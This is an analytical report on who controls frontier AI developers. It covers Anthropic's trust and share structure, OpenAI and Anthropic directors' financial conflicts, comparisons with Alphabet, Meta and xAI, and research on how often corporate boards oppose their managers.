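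This arrangement separates the founders' control from their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for the seven founders that add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They could keep that pledge and still outvote everybody else, whereas founders of an ordinary company would lose most of their votes by giving away that much.

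Outside investors have lost influence. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat to give investors from its third major funding round onward direct representation. Under the new structure, the Class F share can decide the election of every director the trust does not choose, and investors no longer seem to have a guaranteed seat. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of stock at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), yet the Class N shares that Anthropic created for such partners carry almost no votes. In Google's case, this restriction stops a competitor from helping to pick Anthropic's directors.

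The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from several requirements about independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors. Hastings is lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up a safety and risk committee.

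Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. When the Class F share expires, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the stockholder-elected directors at a single meeting. Large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered terms this century because they make boards less responsive to investors, but that is much of their appeal for a company worried about a takeover by people who do not share its mission.

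### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's 2023 announcement described "failsafe" provisions that allow a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic wanted to be able to repair a design that few companies had tried. The required supermajority grows as the trust gains seats, because Anthropic also wanted to make an "end run" around the trustees harder as the stakes rose. It expected most changes to have the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders.

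Anthropic did not give the size of the supermajority, but an unnamed source has put it at 85%. If that is right, holders of slightly more than 15% of the relevant shares could block an override of the trust. In the October 2026 charter, loops found no provision that would let stockholders override the trust. The charter did allow Class T shares to be converted into ordinary ones, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several share classes. This led loops to infer that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

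The listing appears to have changed who holds this power. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' part in this probably depends on Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters. Anthropic allocates these shares almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity, and they expire with the founders' share.

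If thezvi is right, the people who can overrule the trust are largely the executives its directors supervise and the staff who report to those executives. Tying the employees' votes to charitable pledges may reduce this conflict of interest, since an employee who has promised shares to charity gains less from a rise in their price. But many employees' careers would still depend on managers who had taken a side. The override also expires, and unless another replaces it, the trust will become harder to remove after the founders leave, when thezvi expects it to run the company.

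Anthropic's filing also provides for the Class T share to pass to someone with no commitment to the mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This is a fairly weak safeguard, because only stockholders with a substantial holding can sue over how a PBC balances profit and mission.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think that trusts and charities of this kind can defeat their own purpose. Gioino (2026) describes their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and interviews Fried in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried and Reiter count three businesses whose investors accepted mission guardians who could override them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

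In 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker known for its political campaigns. As part of the deal, Unilever accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Counter-boycotts and lawsuits followed, and US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever investments held by their pension funds. Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the next few months.

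In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians cost investors a great deal of money and harmed their own cause.

They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman returned within days of his dismissal and most of the directors responsible left. Fried doubts that the 2025 restructuring solved the problem, because the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors. He does not expect the present directors to do anything drastic, but he argues that a structure has to work for decades, including under successors who may be less agreeable.

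Fried considers Anthropic's model the better one because investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. He expects guardians who know this to push the company in their direction but stop before investors revolt. Fried and Reiter also regard the trust as less powerful than OpenAI's Foundation because it chooses only a majority of the directors, and some board decisions need more than a majority. Fried still expects the trust to slow decisions down, and he says that Anthropic's arrangement has not yet been seriously tested.

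Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the Unilever losses are hard to attribute to the ice-cream dispute alone. Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, when investors disliked its bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business. Fried's remark that all of OpenAI's safety-minded directors have gone is true of those who left after the 2023 crisis, but Fried overlooks Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Christiano has joined since.

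A more basic objection is that trustees who retreat whenever investors object strongly will have the least effect when safety is most expensive, and Anthropic set up the trust for such cases. Fried would reply that a defiant guardian may end up with no influence, as at Ben & Jerry's. His reply is strongest when investors can later reverse the guardian's decision, as Unilever did. It is weaker when a delay of even a few months is valuable, for instance because it gives engineers time to fix a dangerous flaw before a model's release.

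Fried and Reiter also wrote before Anthropic published its prospectus. If the founders and employees now hold the override, public investors no longer have the protection that Fried considered essential and must rely on the founders to restrain the trust.

### How ten-vote shares keep a founder in control

Founders of technology companies usually keep control through a simpler arrangement, dual-class stock, in which their shares carry more votes than the ones sold to the public. Suppose a founder owns 100 Class B shares with ten votes each, and outside investors own 900 Class A shares with one vote each. The founder owns 10% of the company but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%.

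The company has nine directors, and stockholders vote on each seat separately. Even if the outside investors, who own 90% of the company, all support a rival list of candidates, each rival gets 900 votes and each of the founder's candidates gets 1,000. The founder's candidates therefore win all nine seats.

More generally, a founder whose ten-vote shares make up a fraction *f* of all shares has 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*) of the votes. The founder has a majority when *f* is greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

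Selling shares can end this control, because ten-vote shares normally turn into one-vote shares when the founder sells them. If the founder in the example sold 20, he would have 800 votes against 920 and could lose every seat. Non-voting shares help him avoid this. The company could issue 1,000 of them to raise money or pay its staff, which would cut his economic stake to 5% but leave him with 52.6% of the votes. Anthropic's Class F share goes further, because its 50.1% does not depend on how much stock the founders own.

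Dual-class stock is now common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The figures suggest that founder control need not hurt investors. They do not show that it helps, because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control when investors are eager to buy anyway. Share prices also do not measure harm to people outside the company.

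### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten, and its Class C shares none. According to its 2025 filings, the co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held slightly more than half of the votes, enough to elect the whole board, though neither had a majority alone.

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most advanced AI models, is part of Alphabet and has no independent board that could overrule Alphabet. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. They had considered legal structures used by non-profit organisations. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind remained an ordinary subsidiary.

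DeepMind's situation differed from Anthropic's mostly in timing. Anthropic's founders designed the trust while they controlled the company and could offer investors shares on those terms. DeepMind's leaders were asking an owner to give up authority it had already bought, and they had little to offer in return.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chief executive and chairman, has enough votes to decide every board election. According to the company's 2025 filings, he held about 61% of the votes, although he owned only about 13% of the shares. Meta's directors therefore supervise a chief executive who can replace all of them. Other shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, but they cannot pass one that he opposes.

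Meta resisted activist shareholders for years when they tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A board that depended on those shareholders might have acted sooner, or it might have made the same choices, since many ordinary investors care more about growth than about social policy.

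Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but the company dropped that status the following year. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which sold shares to the public in June. That sale concentrated power in Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, whereas The Straits Times notes that Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven founders. Four of the seven must agree before the group can use its joint share. This gives Dario Amodei's colleagues a check on him that Zuckerberg's and Musk's colleagues lack, although the other founders are his long-standing friends and relatives, and several work for him.

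The table compares the present arrangements, with OpenAI included for reference.

| Developer | Who appoints the directors | Who can remove them | Who can override the appointing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation; also two-thirds of shareholders, within limits | No other shareholder, while the Foundation keeps its special shares |
| Anthropic | The LTBT chooses four; the co-founders' votes decide the other three | The LTBT for its four; presumably the co-founders for the rest | Co-founders and employees together, according to thezvi |
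| Google DeepMind (Alphabet's board) | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Page and Brin, if they vote together | No other shareholder, while the two hold most of the votes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | No other shareholder, while he holds most of the votes |
| xAI | SpaceX, under Musk | SpaceX, under Musk | No separate trust or charity |

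## What do the directors of AI developers stand to gain or lose?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and the only manager on its boards, owns no OpenAI shares directly. Much of his known wealth is in other companies, several of which do business with OpenAI. At Anthropic, the two founders on the board each own almost $20 billion of its stock, while the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose own far less.

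Some of these facts rest on stronger evidence than others. Many of those about OpenAI come from Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. At the trial in spring 2026, executives testified under oath and lawyers showed the court financial records. Anthropic had to list its directors' holdings in the prospectus for its share sale, and investors can sue over serious errors in a prospectus. The main source for two of OpenAI's other directors is a web page by critics of the company.

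### Altman's outside investments

On 12 May 2026, Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI, with their value at the end of 2025. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the largest were:

- $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build the first fusion power plant;
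- $633 million in Stripe, a financial software company;
- $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs.

These three make up nearly all of the total. The list also included the chip maker Cerebras and several small software, device and drug companies. Altman had sold his shares in the social media company Reddit by the end of 2025. They were worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in 2024.

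The value of Altman's stake in Helion is the least certain of the large figures. He owns about a third of the company, which has no revenue and which private investors have valued at $5.4 billion. He might not be able to sell his stake at that valuation.

Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect stake in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a start-up incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also testified that he gave the charity $3.75 million when it started, and later gave its early employees equity interests of his own worth several times as much.

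A chief executive with no direct shares in the company gains little when its value rises, which may make it easier for him to delay a lucrative product, but he also loses little when it overpays a supplier. Suppose OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $90 million and the supplier's value rose by the same amount. An executive who owned a third of the supplier and none of OpenAI would gain $30 million at no cost to himself. If he also owned a third of OpenAI, his loss there would cancel the gain. There is no public proof that OpenAI overpaid any of Altman's companies, but his lack of shares removes one of the usual reasons to trust that it did not.

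### Helion

In 2015, Altman first invested in Helion, whose founders were already his friends, and became chairman of its board. In 2021, he put in $375 million of a $500 million funding round, according to GeekWire. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal.

OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024. Altman said that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, and he described the agreement as a way to have the opportunity to do so later. Even so, such an agreement could be valuable to a company without revenue, because it shows investors that a large customer is interested.

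In March 2026 Altman left Helion's board while the companies explored a larger deal. He testified that he knew of a second agreement that month but not its details. Leaving the board ended his duties as a Helion director, but he kept his shares, so most of his financial conflict remained.

When Molo asked what his recusal had covered in practice, Altman said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". This leaves out the earlier stages, when a company decides what it needs and which suppliers to consider. Altman said he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, so he can hardly avoid decisions that affect Helion's prospects, such as how many data centres to build.

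### Reddit

In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to pay for access to Reddit's content, in a deal that GeekWire values at $200 million. Altman took part in the negotiations while holding a large stake in Reddit. If the deal raised Reddit's share price by 10%, for example, a $600 million stake would gain $60 million in value.

Altman testified that the deal came out of mediation after a threat of legal action, and that OpenAI's board asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. The board was to approve any final terms, and others were in the room with him. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations.

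If Altman's account is accurate, he neither hid his interest nor approved his own deal. But the recusal he describes covered only the approval, and he still negotiated the terms. The board could reject those terms, but it could not easily know whether a negotiator without Reddit shares would have obtained better ones.

### Cerebras

Cerebras makes unusually large chips for running AI models. Altman's stake in it was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, before the company went public. That is about a five-hundredth of the value of his Helion stake. Even if the Cerebras stake tripled in value, the gain would be less than 0.2% of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes attributes to him.

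Reuters values OpenAI's contract with Cerebras at $10 billion, while Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* puts it at over $20 billion. Both figures probably describe the same agreement. The higher one covers 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which Converge Digest's *Cerebras files for IPO with wafer scale alternative to GPUs* links to the agreement the companies announced in January 2026.

The higher figure also fits Cerebras's accounts better. At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned, a significant portion of it from OpenAI, according to MicroVentures' *Dissecting Cerebras S-1*. If OpenAI accounted for only $10 billion, other customers would have had to commit more than $14 billion to a company whose total revenue that year was $510 million. It is unclear whether the two companies later enlarged the deal from $10 billion or only disclosed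 more of its value.

The critics' web page, *OpenAI Report Card*, lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its director Adam D'Angelo as Cerebras shareholders along with Altman, and calls the Cerebras contract part of a "pattern of self-dealing". The shareholdings would create a conflict of interest for all three men. To establish self-dealing, critics would also need to show that the men used their positions to influence the deal, and there is much less public evidence about that.

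OpenAI itself also stood to profit from Cerebras's stock-market listing. Weinberg reported in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that OpenAI could eventually gain more than $5 billion. That would be far more than Altman's gain, which weakens the suspicion that the contract mainly served insiders. But it also gives OpenAI a reason to care about its supplier's share price, in addition to the cost and quality of the chips.

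### What recusal leaves open

The table sets out what is known about Altman's part in each deal. The entries on his role rest largely on his own testimony.

| Deal | Who proposed it | Who negotiated | What Altman stepped out of | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion, 2024 | Altman asked the board to explore it | Unclear | The decision to proceed and final approval, for both companies | Unclear, but not Altman by his account |
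| Reddit, 2024 | It arose from mediation | Altman, with others present | Final approval | OpenAI's board was to approve the terms |
| Cerebras, announced 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Critics reply that a conflicted person can shape a deal before recusing himself, as Altman did when he openly recommended Helion to the board. The employees who negotiate in his place still report to him, and they probably know which companies he has invested in. This can affect how hard they bargain even if he gives them no instructions.

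However, there are good reasons to let a conflicted executive suggest a deal. Altman knows the energy industry partly because he invests in it, and OpenAI would lose useful ideas if he could never mention a company he partly owned. Microsoft has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant starting in 2028, so at least one other large buyer takes Helion seriously. But Microsoft is also a major OpenAI shareholder, so it is not a wholly independent judge of Altman's investments.

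The concern is greater when such proposals recur. GeekWire cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space in the summer of 2025 about partnering with OpenAI on data centres in space. He has invested in Stoke through his family office. A board can handle one conflicted deal by excluding him from the vote, but if he keeps suggesting companies he has invested in, it may also need to ask which of their competitors were never proposed. A congressional committee and ten state attorneys general have since raised questions about his conflicts.

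### Other interests at OpenAI

Brockman testified in the same trial that his stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion and that he had not invested any of his own money in the company, according to AP. At the $852 billion valuation AP gives for OpenAI, he owns about 3.5%, so each 1% change in the company's value changes his wealth by roughly $300 million. Brockman, a former director, no longer has a seat on either board, but as president he can still influence what the directors hear about a product and the cost of delaying it.

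D'Angelo co-founded Quora, which runs a question-and-answer site and Poe, a service offering chatbots from several AI developers. He therefore has an interest in the price and quality of OpenAI's models and those of its competitors. If *OpenAI Report Card* is right that he owns shares in Cerebras, they would create a more direct conflict in any vote on the Cerebras contract. The seriousness of that conflict would also depend on the size of his holding, which the critics do not give.

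Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, is also chief executive of Sierra, which builds AI agents for customer service. The same critics point out that Sierra is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". The label indicates a business relationship but not how much money is involved. Sierra could benefit if OpenAI released a better model sooner or offered its partners good terms. Taylor could recuse himself from a vote on Sierra's contract, but he could not realistically recuse himself from every vote on releasing a model.

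David Vélez runs Nubank and Robin Vince runs BNY. Both companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, and Not For Private Gain warns that these relationships may create conflicts of interest. A customer wants low prices and useful products, and may therefore dislike delays. But banks are attractive targets for hackers, so both companies could suffer if OpenAI released a model that made cyberattacks easier. The two men's business interests therefore do not clearly favour either speed or caution.

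According to Not For Private Gain, a majority of directors on both boards have ties to OpenAI's business that could affect their judgement. The group counts directors who run significant customers of the company and those with interests in the AI sector. These ties differ greatly in strength. Altman, who owns a third of Helion, stands to gain far more from one contract than a bank's chief executive normally would from a software purchase.

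### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders have nearly equal stakes of about 240 million shares each. Lichtenberg (2026) valued each founder's wealth at about $14 billion in October 2026. At the following month's offer price of $83 a share, each stake was worth nearly $20 billion.

Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million before costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. They kept more than 98% of their shares. A 1% change in the share price now changes the value of chief executive Dario Amodei's shares by about $197 million. His 2025 pay package was worth $17.96 million, including $2.75 million for personal security, according to Financial Express. His sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board, received $16.41 million. Their shares therefore give them a much stronger financial incentive than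 their annual pay.

Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* also reports that the founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropy. Each of them would still have about $4 billion left at the offer price. The pledge reduces what they can spend on themselves but does not make them indifferent to the share price. Someone who expects to save lives with donated shares may want those shares to be worth as much as possible, and may feel better about that motive than about getting rich.

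### Directors and trustees at Anthropic

Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are not allowed to own Anthropic shares, but the directors they choose are. The table shows directors' holdings after the offering, valued at $83 a share and based on Financial Express' account of the prospectus. Planned purchases are separate because the filing recorded interest in buying, not completed sales.

| Director | Shares, options and stock units | Value at $83 | Other interest |
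|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 237.3 million | About $19.7 billion | Votes another 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds |
| Daniela Amodei | 238.0 million | About $19.8 billion | Her disclosed holdings include her husband's stock awards |
| Vas Narasimhan (chosen by the trust) | 176,050 | $14.6 million | None listed |
| Reed Hastings (chosen by the trust) | 9,410 | $0.8 million | A charitable fund he set up might buy up to $300 million |
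| Chris Liddell (chosen by the trust) | 9,410 | $0.8 million | He and his wife might buy up to $3 million |
| Yasmin Razavi | None in her own name | – | Helps run Spark Capital funds that own shares |

Narasimhan bought most of his stake. A company that he and his wife own paid $9,999,614 for 16,977 preferred shares, and it now holds 169,770 ordinary shares, exactly ten times as many. If those are the same shares after a conversion or split, the couple paid about $59 for each current share and had a paper gain of roughly $4 million at the offer price. Narasimhan sits on the safety and risk committee, and a 10% fall in the share price after a delayed release would cost him about $1.5 million. That may matter little to him as chief executive of Novartis, but the trustees who appointed him are not allowed to take such a risk.

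The size of an investment can be a misleading measure of what a director stands to gain. Hastings's $300 million would come from a donor-advised fund, which holds money that a donor has already given to charity. He could not keep the profits, though he might still want the fund to do well. Razavi's holding is listed as zero, and she disclaims ownership of the Spark funds' shares. But partners in such firms usually receive part of the profits, so she probably gains when Anthropic's value rises. The co-founders' votes now decide who holds her seat, which may give her a second reason to agree with them.

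Anthropic had no formal pay policy for outside directors before September 2026. The new policy gives them $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, $325,000 a year in stock, according to Financial Express. Chairing a committee adds $30,000. About three-quarters of the standard package is in stock, so directors who start with few shares will gradually acquire more. At most companies, stock pay is meant to align directors' interests with those of shareholders, but at Anthropic this is in tension with the trust's purpose of choosing directors who will sometimes put safety before returns.

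Anthropic's trustees each receive $400,000 a year in cash, except the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who receives $425,000. Their pay is not allowed to depend on Anthropic's profits or actions. Anthropic calls them "financially disinterested", which is accurate as far as shares are concerned. But *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that a trustee's fellow trustees can renew their term without limit. The pay therefore gives a trustee one more reason to stay on good terms with the others.

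Shah will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds Anthropic shares. He will not profit personally from the shares, but the fund will have more to give away when their price is high. The founders who have pledged their shares to charity are in a similar position.

Amazon and Google, which held 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the offering, have more influence as suppliers than as shareholders. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121 billion with Google, and the contracts set conditions on some of its financing. Zinner cautions that a supplier may hold such rights without having used them to pressure the company.

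The commitments may still affect directors who own few or no shares. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual obligations fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. If the board held back a major model for safety reasons, the company would have to keep paying for data centres while earning less from them. All the directors would have to consider that.

### Incentives that no filing shows

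Several directors may care more about their reputations than their shares, though reputation is harder to measure. Hastings, Vince and Narasimhan were successful before they joined AI boards, and an accident that a board could have prevented might damage their standing elsewhere. They could also lose standing among investors and other executives if they stopped a release over a danger that turned out to be exaggerated. They may be easier to blame for the second mistake, because people would notice a missed launch but not an accident that never happened.

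Social incentives can be at least as strong as financial ones. The Amodei siblings hold two of Anthropic's seven board seats. Altman told the jury that he wanted to stand up for Brockman and their fellow co-founder Ilya Sutskever when Musk proposed how to divide the equity in 2017. He described his return to OpenAI after his dismissal as running "back into a burning building" to save the company and its mission. He was testifying in his own defence, but loyalty to colleagues could plausibly explain why a chief executive without direct shares would work so hard for a company.

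Beliefs about AI could outweigh all of these interests. A director who shares Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk of losing control of AI within three years may accept enormous losses to prevent it. But fear of AI does not always lead to caution. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that using AI to improve AI is the core of its business plan, and warns that it will lose to rivals otherwise. Directors who think their company is the most careful developer may therefore decide that falling behind is the greater danger. A large shareholding would lead them to the same decision, so an outsider would struggle to tell which had motivated them.

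Filings also reveal little about directors' feelings toward rival companies. All seven Anthropic founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, and Christiano has had roles at both developers. Liddell was once Microsoft's chief financial officer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026), and Microsoft now owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

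Such ties could matter a great deal to OpenAI's charter commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. If Anthropic were that project, OpenAI's directors would have to decide whether they trusted people who had left their company, and Anthropic's directors whether to accept the help.

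## Do directors' incentives predict their decisions at other companies?

On the boards that researchers have been able to study, directors approve nearly everything managers propose. Money, reputation and friendship affect how often directors object, but usually too little for an outsider to predict how a particular director will vote.

An incentive can "predict" directors' decisions in the sense that it correlates with them, affects them or allows someone to forecast them. Suppose that university friends of the chief executive dissent less often than other directors. This correlation reflects a causal effect only if the same directors would have dissented more without the friendship. That is harder to show, because a chief executive may appoint agreeable people who also happen to be friends. A forecast would use the friendship to say in advance how one director will vote on one proposal,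 and a real effect may be too small for that. Critics who point to a director's shares often imply a forecast, but nearly all the research measures correlations or average effects.

### Why votes are hard to study

Companies in the United States and most other large markets do not publish how their directors vote, so researchers there usually study outcomes, such as whether a board dismisses a chief executive whose company does badly.

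Companies also choose their directors, which distorts comparisons between directors at different companies. A well-run company may appoint watchful directors and give them little to object to. They would rarely dissent, so a researcher who compared them with directors elsewhere could wrongly conclude that watchfulness makes no difference.

Managers can also avoid a defeat by never putting a proposal to a vote. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) found signs of this in China, where independent directors may serve at most two three-year terms at a company. On the same board, directors in their first term dissented less than colleagues in their second, presumably because they still hoped for reappointment. In comparisons across boards, the gap disappeared and even reversed slightly. Jiang, Wan and Zhao think managers hold back dubious proposals when directors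 are ready to object. A long record of unanimous votes may therefore mean either that directors are reluctant to dissent or that managers withhold proposals they expect directors to oppose.

### How often boards refuse their managers

The most direct evidence on what boards do comes from the minutes of their meetings. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) draws on uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies, nine wholly owned by the state and two about half owned by it. The minutes cover a year at each company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in all. Schwartz-Ziv coded every item by hand, recording what the board discussed, whether it decided anything, and whether it followed the chief executive.

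The boards made 1,037 decisions and heard 1,422 updates that required no decision. In 99% of decisions, managers gave the board only one option. The boards rejected the chief executive's proposal outright in 0.9% of cases and in part in another 1.5%. They rejected a proposal wholly or partly in 1% of cases on business questions, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. In 3.3% of cases, at least one director voted differently from the rest.

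The boards were more active than their votes imply. In 63% of meetings, they asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. At two of the companies, directors thought the proposed annual budget was far too large. One board's minutes record a refusal, and the chief executive had to write a smaller budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget, so the minutes record an approval despite their objection.

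They also show that research relying on public information can mistake a forced departure for a voluntary one. Four of the eleven companies replaced or were replacing their chief executive that year. In at least two of the four cases, the directors had pushed the executive out, but the departure would have looked voluntary from outside. One company announced that its chief executive had accepted another job and thanked him for his contribution.

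Chinese data cover far more companies, though in less detail. Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to publish their independent directors' votes. Jiang and colleagues collected all 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. These proposals came up at 609 meetings, which they estimate was about 0.6% of all board meetings. Only 5.9% of independent directors dissented at least once in those nine years. More than two-thirds of the disputed proposals had a single dissenter, and 92% passed.

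In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, Khanna and Ma (2013) suspect that the Chinese figures give a lower bound on disagreement. A company that must publish dissent has a reason to settle disputes before the vote. The Israeli figures are higher, which fits this idea, but they cover only eleven state-controlled companies, too few to confirm it.

### Which directors dissent

Jiang and colleagues' main test compares independent directors who voted on the same proposal at the same company, so differences between companies cannot explain the results. The drawback is that the test uses only the 721 proposals on which the independent directors split. About 34% of the votes on those proposals were dissents.

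| Characteristic of the director | Change in dissent on a disputed proposal |
|---|---|
| Ten years older | Down about 2.8 percentage points |
| In first term, not second | Down about 5 points |
| More press coverage (one standard deviation) | Up about 4 points |
| More board seats (one standard deviation) | Up 2.5 to 4.1 points |
| Lawyer, compared with consultants, engineers, retirees and others | Odds 1.8 to 2 times as high |

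Younger directors have longer careers ahead of them, and well-known directors have more reputation to lose. Both groups dissented more, which suggests that many directors wanted to be seen as diligent. Age mattered much more among directors whom the press had mentioned favourably or neutrally. In that group, about 15% of the sample, being ten years older cut the likelihood of dissent by 22.5 percentage points, from 45.6%.

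Directors dissented less if they had a social tie to the chairman, chief executive or ultimate owner, such as overlapping time at the same university, a shared employer or military unit, or the same home town or province. Directors who ran other companies were less likely to dissent than those from any other profession. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these executives naturally sympathise with management, though they might also be better judges of which risks are normal in business. Several outside directors of OpenAI and Anthropic run large companies.

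In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), Ma and Khanna found that independent directors in China were more likely to dissent after the chairman who had appointed them left the board, and in the last 60 days before the chairman's departure or their own. They conclude that directors give support in return for their appointment, and stop when there is little left to exchange. But trouble at a company might cause both the chairman's departure and more disputes, so the timing does not prove that gratitude had kept directors quiet. In the working paper version, Ma and Khanna report that directors who dissented usually gave mild reasons and rarely criticised managers openly.

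### Pay, reputation and the fear of punishment

Share prices can greatly affect what outside directors earn. *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors* (Yermack, 2002) followed 734 outside directors who joined Fortune 500 boards between 1994 and 1996. The median director's stake grew from $21,000 at the start to $375,000 by the fifth annual filing. Among those who stayed that long, about 8% received more than $1 million from their annual retainers and the growth in the value of those awards.

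The published version (2004) combines pay with the risk of losing the board seat and the chance of gaining seats on other boards. Together, these gave a director about 11 cents for every $1,000 rise in the company's value, or $110,000 if it rose by $1 billion. A change of one standard deviation in the company's performance, as in a typical good or bad year, changed a director's wealth by about $285,000.

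Yermack measured the size of the incentive but did not test whether directors with more at stake voted differently. The rate per $1,000 can also mislead when a company is very large. Vas Narasimhan's shares in Anthropic give him only about one cent per $1,000, roughly a tenth of Yermack's figure, even though they are worth millions of dollars.

Reputation appears to affect how directors spend their time. In *Independent Director Incentives*, Masulis and Mobbs (2013) studied people who sat on several boards and ranked each person's seats by prestige, using company size as a rough measure. When a seat rose in a director's ranking for reasons outside the director's control, the director attended more of that board's meetings and the company later performed better. Boards with more independent directors for whom the seat ranked high were also more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor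 results, according to the paper's abstract.

Large companies differ from small ones in many ways, so size might have produced this pattern. Masulis (2013) says that matching companies by size and randomly reassigning directors to boards both reduced that concern. But a director who attends meetings more often is not necessarily more willing to confront managers, and higher shareholder returns are a poor measure of whether a board protected anyone else.

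The evidence is mixed on whether directors' reputations suffer when they fail to supervise managers. In 2006 and 2007, it emerged that many American companies had backdated executives' stock options to days when the share price was low, which made the options more valuable. Ertimur and Maber found that members of these companies' pay committees lost votes and were more likely to lose their seats, but did not suffer similar penalties on their other boards. If directors risk losing only their seat at the company where they failed, that risk may not be a strong incentive to supervise managers well.

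Dissent also carries risks, so directors cannot count on being rewarded for it. In Jiang and colleagues' data, companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of other directors. Dissenters were also more likely to leave before their term ended (10.7% against 7.1%). Over the next three years, however, they gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues from the same board. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of China, found that vigilant directors lost more directorships and that the market did not reward them in the long run, possibly because many companies prefer lax supervision.

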